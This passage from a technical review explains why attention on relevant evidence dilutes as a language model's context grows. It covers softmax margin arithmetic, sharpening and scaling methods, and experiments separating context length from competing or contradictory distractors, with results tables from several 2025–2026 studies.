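The other models gained less. Qwen3-8B improved by 0.89 points at 128,000 tokens, slightly less than when Ma and Okazaki masked random heads instead. Two Olmo-3 models improved by about half a point at 64,000 tokens, their maximum length. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference to how widely each model spreads retrieval across its heads. In Llama, a few heads do most of the copying, so masking them produces clearly worse answers to train against. In Qwen3 and Olmo-3, the remaining heads can partly compensate for the masked ones. Four models are thin evidence for this explanation, and none had more than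 about eight billion weights.

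## Why attention on a fact thins as the context grows

In the path-following task described earlier, retrieval heads kept ranking the right item near the top while the attention weight on it fell. Dilution alone can produce this pattern, because each added position, even one irrelevant to the question, takes a little weight from the evidence.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a text has n positions. One holds the evidence, and the other n − 1 all have attention scores lower by a margin m. The softmax formula then reduces to

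weight on the evidence = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) × exp(−m))

A margin of 8 gives the evidence about 3,000 times the weight of any other single position. That is enough in a short text but not in a long one:

| Positions | Weight on the evidence at margin 8 | Margin needed for a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 |

At 100,000 positions, the evidence still scores higher than any other position by a wide margin, but the other positions together hold 97% of the attention weight. If a text becomes a hundred times longer, that margin must grow by ln 100, or about 4.6, to keep the same share of weight on the evidence. The model may still answer correctly if the values at the other positions add little to the output, as with the ignored symbols in flip-flop strings.

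Real scores vary, but a similar rule holds. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) proves that if every other position scores at least m below the target, their combined weight is at most (n − 1) × exp(−m). A margin of ln((n − 1)/ε) therefore keeps that weight below ε. For 100,000 positions and ε = 0.25, this margin is 12.9, close to the 12.6 in the table.

Margins measured in real retrieval heads can be far smaller. *ZenMargin* (2026), which proposes a way to compute attention with 4-bit numbers, measured them in two models with three billion weights each. The models had to combine two facts from texts of 8,000 to 31,000 tokens, and only heads that put more than 20% of their attention on the evidence were included. In 75–88% of cases the evidence's margin over a distractor was below 1, and the median margins ranged from −0.89 to 0.16. A head can put a large share of its attention on the evidence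 despite a negative margin if the evidence spans several tokens whose weights add up. These heads evidently scored most of the text much lower than the evidence, and only a few positions competed closely with it.

Such small margins are easy to disturb. Rounding to ordinary 4-bit numbers added 1.04–1.23 of noise to the scores, which removed 10–15% of the attention on the evidence at 31,000 tokens. A more precise 4-bit format cut the noise to about 0.1 and preserved all of that attention.

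### Why a fixed head cannot stay sharp at every length

A head could avoid dilution if its margins kept growing with the text. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that in a standard transformer they cannot grow forever. Their proof starts with a head whose scores always stay between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. Let δ be the difference between the two, called the spread. The top of the softmax fraction is at most exp(maximum), and the bottom is at least n × exp(minimum), so

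any attention weight ≤ exp(δ) / n

As n grows, this limit falls to zero for every position, including the evidence.

The second step shows that a transformer's attention scores are bounded. The model's vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the first layer lie within a bounded region. A feed-forward layer is a continuous function, so it maps a closed, bounded region to another one. An attention layer outputs a weighted average, which stays within the region that contains the values it averages. Queries, keys and their products therefore stay bounded at every layer, however long the text is. For any positive threshold, every attention weight in the head falls below it once the text is long enough.

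The theorem does not apply if a head attends only to a fixed number of positions, or if the input includes a position number that grows without limit, as in the one-layer flip-flop model. It also does not specify how long a text must be before dilution matters.

Veličković and colleagues showed the effect in a small model with one attention head. They trained it on sets of up to 16 items to report a feature of the largest item. With 16 items, it was right 98.6% of the time and concentrated its attention on the correct item. Accuracy fell to 53.8% with 1,024 items and 12.4% with 16,384, as the attention weights became closer to uniform. In larger sets, the head also sometimes gave the wrong item the highest score, so dilution was not the only cause.

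How much the theorem limits a working language model depends on the spread of the model's scores. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread on a computer program of about 4,000 tokens. Across the heads of Gemma 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, it averaged 5.69 and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. At the average spread, no position in a text of that length can receive a weight above about 0.07. At the maximum, the bound exceeds one, and so does not limit the weight, until the text reaches about 2.6 million tokens. With this maximum spread as the margin in the dilution formula, a head could still give 96% of its attention to one position among 100,000. Gemma 7B had a similar average spread, but its maximum was 32.74.

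The theorem therefore rules out sharp attention for typical heads at ordinary lengths but is far from ruling it out for the heads with the widest logit spread. Veličković and colleagues did not report which heads those were. Only a small share of heads retrieve facts, so an average over all heads is a poor guide to when retrieval fails.

Once a head puts nearly all its weight on the right position, training does little to increase its margin further, because a larger margin barely changes the output and the training signal fades. A larger spread also requires larger query and key weights or larger input vectors, but many models rescale the input vectors to a standard size. Veličković and colleagues suggest that noise in the training data and the fading training signal may both keep spreads small.

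### How fast the scores must grow

The obvious remedy is to multiply all of a head's scores by a factor that grows with the context length n. This widens every margin, which sharpens attention. Several models and methods already do this, but their factors grow at different rates. Qwen's factor grows as ln n, while the factor in YaRN, a widely used method for extending a model's maximum length, grows as (ln n)².

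In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a simple model to derive a critical multiplier for attention scores. In a context of n tokens, each token has a score of 1 with itself and a lower score ρ with every other token. Multiplying the scores by γ × ln n turns the exponential of the self-score into n^γ, while the exponentials for the other tokens add up to about n^(1 + γρ). The two are equal when γ = 1/(1 − ρ), so with ρ = 0.5 the critical multiplier is 2 × ln n.

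Below the critical value, attention is almost uniform, and each layer pulls the tokens' vectors closer together until they are hard to tell apart. Above it, each token attends only to itself, and attention no longer moves information. The logarithm arises for the same reason as dilution, because the margin required against n competitors at a fixed distance grows as ln n.

Other assumptions about the competing scores give other rates:

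| Competing scores | Required growth of the multiplier | Increase from 1,000 to 100,000 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from a normal distribution | √(ln n) | 1.3 times |
| All a fixed distance below the top | ln n | 1.7 times |
| Keys scattered at random over a sphere in 11 dimensions | n^0.2 | 2.5 times |

In the first case, the highest of n random scores rises with n, so a smaller multiplier is enough. The third comes from Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*. As a text grows, more keys fall close to the query, and the multiplier has to separate the closest key from others that are nearly as close. In d dimensions, the multiplier must grow as n^(2/(d − 1)). At that rate, a few of the nearest keys share most of the attention. A slower rate spreads it over ever more keys, and a faster one puts all of it on the nearest key. Bruno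 and colleagues regard the different laws as compatible, because the right rate depends on how the competing scores are arranged.

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, turned this into a general rule. For each gap t, they count the positions N(t) that score within t of the top, including the top position itself. The critical multiplier is of the order of the largest value of

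ln N(t) / t

over all gaps. Suppose 10 positions are within 1 of the top and all 100,000 are within 10. The first gap gives ln 10 / 1 = 2.3, and the second gives ln 100,000 / 10 = 1.15. The near competitors set the requirement here, although they are a tiny fraction of the text. If all competitors are equally far away, the rule gives Chen and colleagues' ln n.

Hayase and Karakida then compared two trained models, writing the multiplier as a power of ln n. Qwen-7B-Chat predicted the next word best with a power of 2.5 on texts twice its training length and 2.0 on texts four times that length. The powers estimated from the attention scores alone were 2.3 and about 1.75. In a GPT-2-sized model that learned its own multiplier for each length up to 1,024 tokens, the best-fitting power was 0.35–0.46, and the estimate from the scores was 0.52–0.69. Plain ln n, which is a power of 1, was not the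 best choice for either model, and the rule correctly predicted a power above 1 for the first and below 1 for the second.

This is useful evidence against a universal rate, but only indirect evidence about finding facts. Most words in a book or paper can be predicted without retrieving a distant statement, so the multiplier with which a model best predicts the next word may not be the one with which it best retrieves facts.

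### Related and repeated distractors

Long texts tend to repeat themselves, so their distractors often come in groups with similar scores. Park (2026), in *Beyond Multiplicity Correction*, separated two effects of this repetition using a model in which each distractor's score has a part shared with its group and a part of its own. For a fixed number of distractors, raising the correlation within groups makes retrieval easier, because correlated scores behave like fewer independent draws and so produce fewer high scores by chance. Adding more copies makes retrieval harder, because each copy takes a share of the attention weight.

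One possible correction divides each position's weight by the size of its group. This cancels the effect of copying but leaves the high scores that individual members get by chance. Averaging the scores in each group before softmax removes those too. In Park's model, averaging multiplies the score the evidence needs by √ρ, where ρ is the correlation within groups. At ρ = 0.5, the required score is 29% lower.

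Park tried both corrections on questions customers might ask a bank, using match scores from a sentence encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors. Each context covered 77 topics, one of them relevant. The table gives the average weight on the relevant sentences, with the best sharpening chosen separately for each method.

| Context | Ordinary softmax | Divide by group size | Average first |
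|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence per topic | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| Eight identical copies in each of 38 wrong topics | 0.288 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| Eight different sentences in each of 38 wrong topics | 0.234 | 0.342 | 0.440 |
| Four relevant sentences | 0.614 | 0.626 | 0.465 |
| The relevant sentence grouped with three wrong ones | 0.234 | 0.243 | 0.005 |

Averaging helped most when the distractors varied within a topic. It hurt when several relevant sentences differed in how well they matched the question, and it nearly erased the evidence when the grouping was wrong. Park took the correct groups from labels, which a language model does not have when it reads ordinary text. Park also applied averaging inside the attention of a small language model, but the effects on its answers were small and inconsistent, and the model did little better than chance on the task.

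### When the wrong position scores highest

Sharpening cannot change the order of the scores. As in the flip-flop example, it enlarges whichever lead already exists.

Suppose the evidence scores 8, one distractor scores 9, and 99,998 positions of neutral filler score 0:

| Multiplier | Weight on the evidence | Weight on the distractor | Weight on the filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
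| 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | Almost 0 |

Mild sharpening shifts attention weight away from the filler, and some of it moves to the evidence. Stronger sharpening then reduces the evidence's weight again. The distractor has more weight than the evidence throughout, and the gap widens with each increase in sharpening.

Veličković and colleagues designed their remedy, adaptive temperature, around this middle ground. The temperature is a number that divides the scores, so lowering it sharpens attention. They collected cases in which their small model gave the wrong item the highest score, found the temperature that put the most weight on the right one, and fitted a curve that predicts this temperature from the entropy of the attention weights. The method sharpens a head only when its attention is widely spread. Without retraining, it raised accuracy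 from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. The gains were consistent over ten training runs but recovered only a small part of the loss.

Simply adding the same curve to Gemma 2B did not work for a set of thirty algorithms, such as sorting a list. Numbers in these tasks often span several tokens, so a head should not put all its weight on one token. A model fine-tuned with adaptive temperature did better than an ordinarily fine-tuned one on nearly all the algorithms.

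*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also shows that concentrated attention is not enough. It compares larger models, with 345 million weights, that were trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens and tested on longer ones. All three models below use the same position encoding. NSA and HiLS are sparse designs, in which each query first selects a fixed number of blocks of text and attends in detail only to those, so the number of tokens competing for attention in the detailed step stops growing with the text.

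| Model | Change in entropy from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens | Needle accuracy at 32,000 tokens | Needle accuracy at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 2.64 | 75% | 0% |
| NSA | 0.31 | 25% | 9% |
| HiLS | 0.20 | 100% | 100% |

Both sparse models kept their attention about as concentrated as before, but only HiLS kept finding the needle. In the selection step, NSA gave the top rank to the block containing the evidence much less often as texts grew, while HiLS hardly changed. NSA therefore missed the needle because of poor ranking, even though dilution had become less of a problem.

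### What sharpening has achieved

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, trained models with attention that sharpens as the text grows. Scalable-Softmax multiplies the scores by s × ln n, where n is the length of the text and each head learns its own s. If the top score leads the next by more than 1/s, its weight approaches one as the text grows. If all scores lie within 1/s of each other, attention spreads out. With s = 0.43, the required lead is about 2.3 at any length. Nakanishi chose the logarithm after letting a model learn a separate multiplier for each length and finding that the multipliers grew roughly in proportion to ln n.

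The test models had 162 million weights and trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. Those with Scalable-Softmax predicted words in long texts better than the standard model, retrieved needles reasonably well at up to ten times the training length, and gave the needle much more attention. Nakanishi also changed a setting of the position encoding in every model after training. This change hurt the standard model even in short texts, so some of the advantage may come from handling the change better rather than from less dilution. Switching a standard model to Scalable-Softmax for the last eighth of training gave results close to those of a model that had used it throughout, but switching a fully trained model without further training hurt predictions in short texts.

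Hu and colleagues applied similar scaling to their full-attention model after training. It halved the change in entropy at 64,000 tokens, from 2.64 to 1.31, and restored part of the lost retrieval accuracy.

A single multiplier for the whole model does not suit every head, because some need to spread their attention. In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens a head effectively attends to, calculated as one divided by the sum of its squared attention weights. In one first-layer head of Llama-3-8B, this number started at a few hundred and grew roughly in proportion to the text's length. In a head near the top of the model, it stayed at one or two at every length tested. Some heads therefore avoid dilution at the lengths models use, although a narrow focus does not show that a head is attending to the evidence.

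Wang and colleagues proved, for simplified cases, that retrieval heads must sharpen their attention strongly as texts grow, while heads that summarise a whole text must widen theirs. Their method learns a separate sharpening rate for each head, and it extended models to longer texts better than YaRN did. It also learns new settings for the position encoding, so the sharpening accounts for only part of that improvement.

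*DySCO*, which needs no training, is more selective still. Before each new token, it averages the attention of the retrieval heads and picks the highest-ranked tokens until they account for at least 95% of that attention, up to 8,192 tokens. It then adds ln β to the scores of those tokens in every head, which multiplies their weights by β before softmax rescales the total to one. In the earlier example with 100,000 positions, β = 100 would restore the evidence's weight from 0.03 to 0.75 if the method picked the evidence and left out the filler.

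The paper compares this with sharpening all scores equally, using a multiplier tuned for each range of lengths. These are the path-following scores for Qwen3-32B:

| Method | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80 | 67 | 32 | 21 |
| Equal sharpening | 82 | 68 | 40 | 19 |
| *DySCO* | 79 | 71 | 46 | 33 |

Both methods change only the attention weights, so their gains are evidence that badly distributed attention caused some of the errors. Equal sharpening is the closer test of dilution because it does not change the ranking, and its benefit was smaller and disappeared at 32,000 tokens. *DySCO* can also rank the evidence above competitors that it does not select, so its gains may partly come from better ranking. Neither method helped the smaller Qwen3-8B much at 32,000 tokens, where its score went from 1 to 2.

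On more realistic tasks with 128,000 tokens, *DySCO* raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, and by 3.5 points on checking claims about whole books. The comparison model already used YaRN. Part of the benefit did not depend on retrieval heads. On LongBench v2 at 64,000 tokens, choosing the tokens with random heads raised the score from 43.4 to 47.0, and retrieval heads raised it to 51.2. On path-following at 16,000 tokens, random heads raised the score by one point and retrieval heads by 14. Choosing the tokens once and keeping them for the whole answer raised it by only four points, because the relevant item changes at every step.

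Equal sharpening sometimes hurt performance. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 46 to 51 on HotpotQA, which asks questions that require combining facts, but lowered it from 61 to 56 on multiple-choice questions about long books. *DySCO* scored 52 on HotpotQA and 62 on the book questions.

### Wider heads

Another approach is to give each head more dimensions in which to tell positions apart. In Bruno and colleagues' model, random keys are less likely to fall close to a query when there are more dimensions, so the multiplier can grow more slowly. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) tested whether wider heads retrieve better. They trained models from scratch with 128, 256 or 512 entries in each query, key and value vector, and used fewer heads in the wider models to keep the number of weights and the amount of computation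 in the attention layers the same.

The scores below are averages over the 13 tasks of RULER, a set of mostly synthetic retrieval tests, at lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens:

| Model | 128 entries | 256 entries | 512 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights (mean of three runs) | 31.3 | 35.5 | 41.2 |
| 3 billion weights (one run) | 35.9 | 36.7 | 50.9 |
| 3 billion weights, after training to follow instructions | 48.3 | 51.8 | 58.5 |

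Scores on short tasks that need no retrieval barely changed. The smaller models' scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 4 to 8 points, but models with the widest heads had the best average at every length.

Width mattered more for queries and keys than for values. Among the smaller models, one with 512 entries for queries and keys but 128 for values scored 37.8, while the reverse scored 31.3, no better than a model with 128 for all three. This fits the idea that selecting the right position is the bottleneck, since a wide value helps little if the head reads it from the wrong place.

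Tokui and colleagues found that neither less dilution nor changes in how heads ranked the tokens fully explained the benefit of wider heads. They also repeated the final stage of training, on long texts, with the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and attention outputs frozen. The score still rose by 7.4 points with the widest heads, but it did not rise with the narrowest. Unfreezing the matrices added about two points at every width. Models with wider heads therefore gained more from long-text training mostly because the rest of the network, including the feed-forward layers and the vectors that represent each token, adapted better.

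## Rival statements and the dispute over length

In an earlier example, a head gave the evidence 0.75 of its attention among 1,000 positions because every other position scored 8 lower. A rival statement can score as high as the evidence. If the passport is in the drawer according to one page and on the shelf according to another, both statements match the question. One rival with an equal score cuts the weight on the evidence from 0.75 to 0.43, and five cut it to 0.16. Lowering the weight as much with neutral filler would take about 3,000 extra positions for one rival and about 15,000 for five.

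A long text may therefore cause errors because it is long or because it contains more statements that compete with the evidence. Most tests of long texts increase both at once, and researchers disagree about which matters more.

### Same length, different content

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, from November 2026, kept the length fixed and changed only the content. Each text contained one sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", at a random place and ended with a question about the code. The rest was either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing statements with the same sentence pattern and a noun picked at random from a list of 51. The test used five models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights.

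On texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B had an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00 with neutral filler and 0.11 to 0.21 with competing statements. Three of the other models also had high accuracy with neutral filler at up to 4,000 tokens. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, whose accuracy was 0.91 at 2,048 tokens.

Nearly all the drop in accuracy came from rival statements, which gave the river a second code because the nouns repeated. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one rival and 0.97 to 1.00 with none, even though many statements in those texts had the same pattern as the evidence. The table shows how the loss grew in Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens. Loss is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the added text reduced the probability of the right code, so a loss of 1 means that code became about 2.7 times less likely.

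| Rivals in the text | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 0.03 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.26 |
| Loss if all the river's codes were equally likely | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 |

These losses are hard to interpret because the question gives no way to tell which of the river's codes is right. Even a careful human reader could only guess. The losses are larger than an even guess would produce, but a model that firmly favoured one code because of its position would also show larger losses on average. At 32,000 tokens, a text contained about 50 rivals, so picking one of the river's codes at random would be right about 2% of the time, and the model did better than that. The low accuracy shows that contradictions in a text are harmful, but not that the model failed to find the evidence. Distractors without a contradiction would test that better,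 but every competing text of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival.

The study also measured how much attention the evidence received in longer texts from the eight heads that attended to it most in a short one. With competing statements, the average fell from 0.51–0.77, depending on the model, to 0.17–0.31. Over 126,473 trials, attention on the evidence explained 35–58% of the variance in loss, and length explained 2–8% (both on a logarithmic scale). The trials covered only lengths from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which limits how much length could explain. Two models tested at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens gave a similar result, but that range is also only fourfold.

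In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until attention on the evidence fell to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. Once attention was accounted for, the number of rivals added almost nothing to the prediction, which fits the idea that rivals do harm by drawing attention away. But in texts without rivals, attention explained only 2–10% of the variance. The study did not change attention to see whether the answers changed, so it cannot establish cause. It also used a single artificial task and small models.

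### Hiding the added text

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. Its experiments inserted filler between the facts of a problem and the question. With about 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower. The model recited the problems in a separate test, so the recitation doesn't prove that it attended to the right facts while solving them.

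The researchers then hid the filler from attention, so that the models could attend only to the facts and the question. The hidden tokens still counted towards position, which left the facts and the question far apart. Accuracy fell anyway:

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 hidden tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three stated numbers | 97% | 47% | 66% | 32% |
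| School mathematics | 86% | 67% | 65% | 49% |
| MMLU | 63% | 42% | 54% | 42% |
| Programming | 57% | 7% | 35% | 27% |

Dilution can't explain these losses, because hidden tokens take no attention from the evidence. They seem to be a pure effect of length.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* objects that hiding tokens creates a strange input. The model in effect reads a short text whose position numbers jump by 30,000, whereas in training, two words that far apart always had 30,000 visible tokens between them. To test this objection, the study ran its code task with the same neutral filler either visible or hidden. At 32,000 tokens, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.96 to 0.99 with the filler visible and 0.48 to 0.54 with it hidden. The drop in accuracy from hiding tokens therefore does not measure the effect of length. The drop was much smaller in the 0.5-billion-weight model.

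The 2025 researchers had linked their results to an earlier explanation, that training biases models towards familiar positions. The two studies therefore disagree less about the cause of the hidden-token losses than their titles suggest.

Another of the 2025 tests used spaces as filler. Accuracy again fell, by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, even with the facts placed right before the question. That placement rules out distance between the facts and the question as the cause, but thousands of spaces in a row are also an unusual input. On MMLU at about 4,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with visible neutral filler, 53.9% with the same filler hidden and 36.0% with spaces.

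The objection does not apply to the test that used essays as filler, because essays are ordinary visible prose. With 26,250 tokens of essays, Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 70.6% to 35.5%. It recovered to 66.7% when the model first recited the relevant facts and then solved the problem from the recited text alone. This method works only if the recitation is accurate. Part of the gain is also unrelated to length, because accuracy rose by 5.6 points on problems without filler.

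### Where irrelevant text still does harm

Newer models also lose accuracy on mathematics problems, which require more than finding a fact, when irrelevant text comes first. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested models that write out their working before answering, placing long extracts from Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad-level problems.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Tokens of working, alone | Tokens of working, after Shakespeare |
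|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The models did not seem to confuse the plays with the problem. Their reasoning mentioned the extra text briefly, if at all. It got shorter mainly because they did less of the checking that usually follows a first answer. In Qwen3-32B, the reasoning before the first answer shrank by 12.4% and the reasoning after it by 36.1%.

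Rodionov and colleagues also removed the last 64 tokens from finished reasoning traces and had the model continue from there. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text, 26% with 128 added tokens and 46% with 16,000. Since the preceding reasoning was identical in each case, the added text itself made the model stop sooner.

Less checking explains only part of the lost accuracy. When the researchers trained a smaller model on problems with irrelevant text, its reasoning returned to nearly its normal length, but adding 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare still lowered its accuracy on an easier test from 96.1% to 93.8%. They did not examine the models' internal computations, so it remains unclear whether attention plays any part.

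By contrast, *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that models produced longer working, and were less accurate, as distractors became more similar to the question. Making the distractors longer did not lengthen the working, so the extra working seems to come from examining misleading material.

Even a short irrelevant sentence can weaken an answer that comes from a model's weights. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) placed "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", which lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. Across five models, they looked for attention heads that contributed less to the right answer because they attended to such sentences. When they blocked about ten of these heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the irrelevant text, the models recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. This is causal evidence that misplaced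 attention accounts for some of the loss.

But attention to the sentence explains only part of the loss. When Kukreja and colleagues blocked all the middle-layer heads at the final position from attending to the sentence, the logit of the right answer rose by at most 0.17. Replacing those heads' outputs with those from a run without the sentence recovered 41–90% of the loss. Most of the change in the heads' outputs must therefore have come from something else, such as vectors that earlier layers had already altered.

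### The first few hard distractors

Search systems often give a model passages that are on the right topic but do not contain the answer. These passages, called hard distractors, compete with the evidence but do not contradict it. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled texts of up to 128,000 tokens with different mixtures of hard distractors and weaker ones. The weaker distractors were either random Wikipedia passages or a few repeated sentences about grass and sky.

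The first few hard distractors caused most of the loss in accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, the first 10% of them accounted for 58% of the total loss, compared with the 10% expected if each did equal harm. Most other models and question sets showed the same pattern.

Gao and colleagues explain this with a version of the dilution formula. If a share p of the distractors is hard,

weight on the evidence = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

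Here a is the total that the distractors would add to the softmax sum if all were weak, b is the total if all were hard, and c is the amount added by the question and instructions, all measured relative to the evidence. If a is 10, b is 3,400 and c is zero, the weight on the evidence is 0.091 with no hard distractors, 0.022 when 1% are hard, 0.003 at 10% and 0.0003 at 100%. The first few hard distractors therefore cause most of the drop.

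The ratio of 340 in this example comes from measurements in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The evidence outscored the repeated sentences by about 7 to 10 and the hard distractors by only 2 to 3. The average gap between the two margins was 5.83, so a hard distractor took about exp(5.83), or 340, times as much attention as repeated sentences of the same length. Under the formula, the first 10% of hard distractors account for 97% of the lost attention, but they accounted for only 58% of the lost accuracy in the Qwen model, so accuracy does not simply follow attention.

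Sharpening attention by dividing all of Llama's attention scores by 0.9 lowered accuracy at every mixture, even though the evidence still scored highest on average. Gao and colleagues suggest that the rest of the model had adapted to ordinary attention during training. Some heads also need to spread their attention, and an average margin can hide individual distractors that outscore the evidence.

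The pattern may explain why a smaller test found only a partial recovery. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave two small models one passage with the answer and 19 hard distractors, then replaced 15 of the distractors with less relevant passages of the same length. One of the models, Phi-2, answered 30.5% of questions exactly right after the change, up from 24.5% but still far below the 52.5% it reached with no distractors. The remaining loss could come from length, but the four hard distractors left in the text may also have been enough to cause most of the drop in accuracy.

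Length mattered again when Gao and colleagues removed passages instead of replacing them. They started with two texts of about 131,000 tokens, removed hard distractors from one and random passages from the other, and tested the models at each step. The token counts below are calculated from the lengths and mixtures they report.

| Text length | Hard tokens left when removing hard passages | Hard tokens left when removing random passages |
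|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 105,000 | 26,000 |
| 47,000 | 21,000 | 26,000 |
| 27,000 | 1,000 | 26,000 |

As the text was shortened to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both cases. Removing hard distractors was clearly better than removing random passages only at the last step, when almost no hard distractors remained. When random passages were removed instead, accuracy improved even though the amount of hard material stayed the same. Ordinary prose therefore lowered accuracy at these lengths, unlike the neutral filler in the code task. Real passages may compete with the evidence for attention more than random numbers do, but the experiment did not measure attention at each step.

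*Back to the Question* (2026) also found that the content and length of added input both lower accuracy, this time in models that answer questions about pictures. Adding five unrelated pictures lowered accuracy by 13.3 points on average, while adding five black images of the same size lowered it by 3.2.

### Why more distractors produce a stronger one

Adding distractors also raises the highest score among them. If their scores vary at random, each new distractor is another chance for one to score as high as the evidence. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) derived a limit on accuracy from this effect.

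They assume that the scores of N distractors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and that the evidence never scores above γ. They also assume that the model does no better than some base accuracy when the weight on the evidence is below a threshold. If the threshold is one half, a single distractor that scores above γ is enough to push the weight below it. The chance that none does is

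Φ(γ/σ)^N

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. With γ = 3 and σ = 1, this chance is 87% for 100 distractors, 26% for 1,000 and almost zero for 10,000. To keep it steady, the evidence's score must grow roughly as σ × √(2 ln N). This is the slow growth rate from the earlier comparison of sharpening rules.

N counts only distractors that could plausibly score as high as the evidence, so a long text of neutral filler may have a small N. Ghaffari and colleagues found that attention on distractor sentences did not follow a normal distribution in two open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The highest values in Llama-3-8B were still within 7% of what the √(2 ln N) rule predicts. The rule's predictions were also close for Gemma-3-4B with 20 and 100 distractors, but far too low with 50.

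They then tested whether Gemma-3-4B could find a hidden code. It made no errors with up to 400 sentences of generic filler, or with up to 100 sentences that gave other kinds of code, such as a backup code. Next they used 50 distractors and varied how many had exactly the same wording as the evidence but a different number. The table compares the number of correct answers in 15 trials with the number expected from guessing.

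| Distractors with identical wording | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 15 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected from guessing among identical sentences | 15 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Ghaffari and colleagues present the steep initial fall as a sign of how few confusable distractors a model can tolerate, but it is weak evidence for their theory. The question did not specify which code was right, and guessing alone would produce almost the same curve.

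Another of their tests had a single right answer. Each text contained 300 records, totaling about 20,000 tokens, and the question named one fictional character. With unrelated records, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored 1.00. When all the records used the same sentence pattern for different characters, GPT-4.1 scored 0.967 and Claude scored 0.889, though Claude's score is based on only 36 valid answers. GPT-4.1 cited the right record even when its answer was wrong, which suggests a fault in extraction rather than routing. Distractors that shared only the evidence's sentence pattern did much less harm than sentences that contradicted the evidence.

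### Earlier values that block the latest

A question can be unambiguous even when the text contains contradictory values, as long as it asks for the latest one. A hospital record may contain dozens of blood pressure readings, but only one is current. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older memories block newer ones. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested language models for a similar effect.

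Each text was a stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock", with 46 categories in mixed order. Each category received between 3 and 400 values, and the model had to give the last value for each. The task resembles a flip-flop string with 46 stored items instead of one. Accuracy fell by roughly the same number of points each time the number of values doubled. It fell more slowly in larger models, but the length of text a model could accept made no significant difference. Telling the models to ignore earlier values helped very little.

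At first, models wrongly gave values from just before the correct one. As more values accumulated, they gave much older values, and eventually some that had never appeared.

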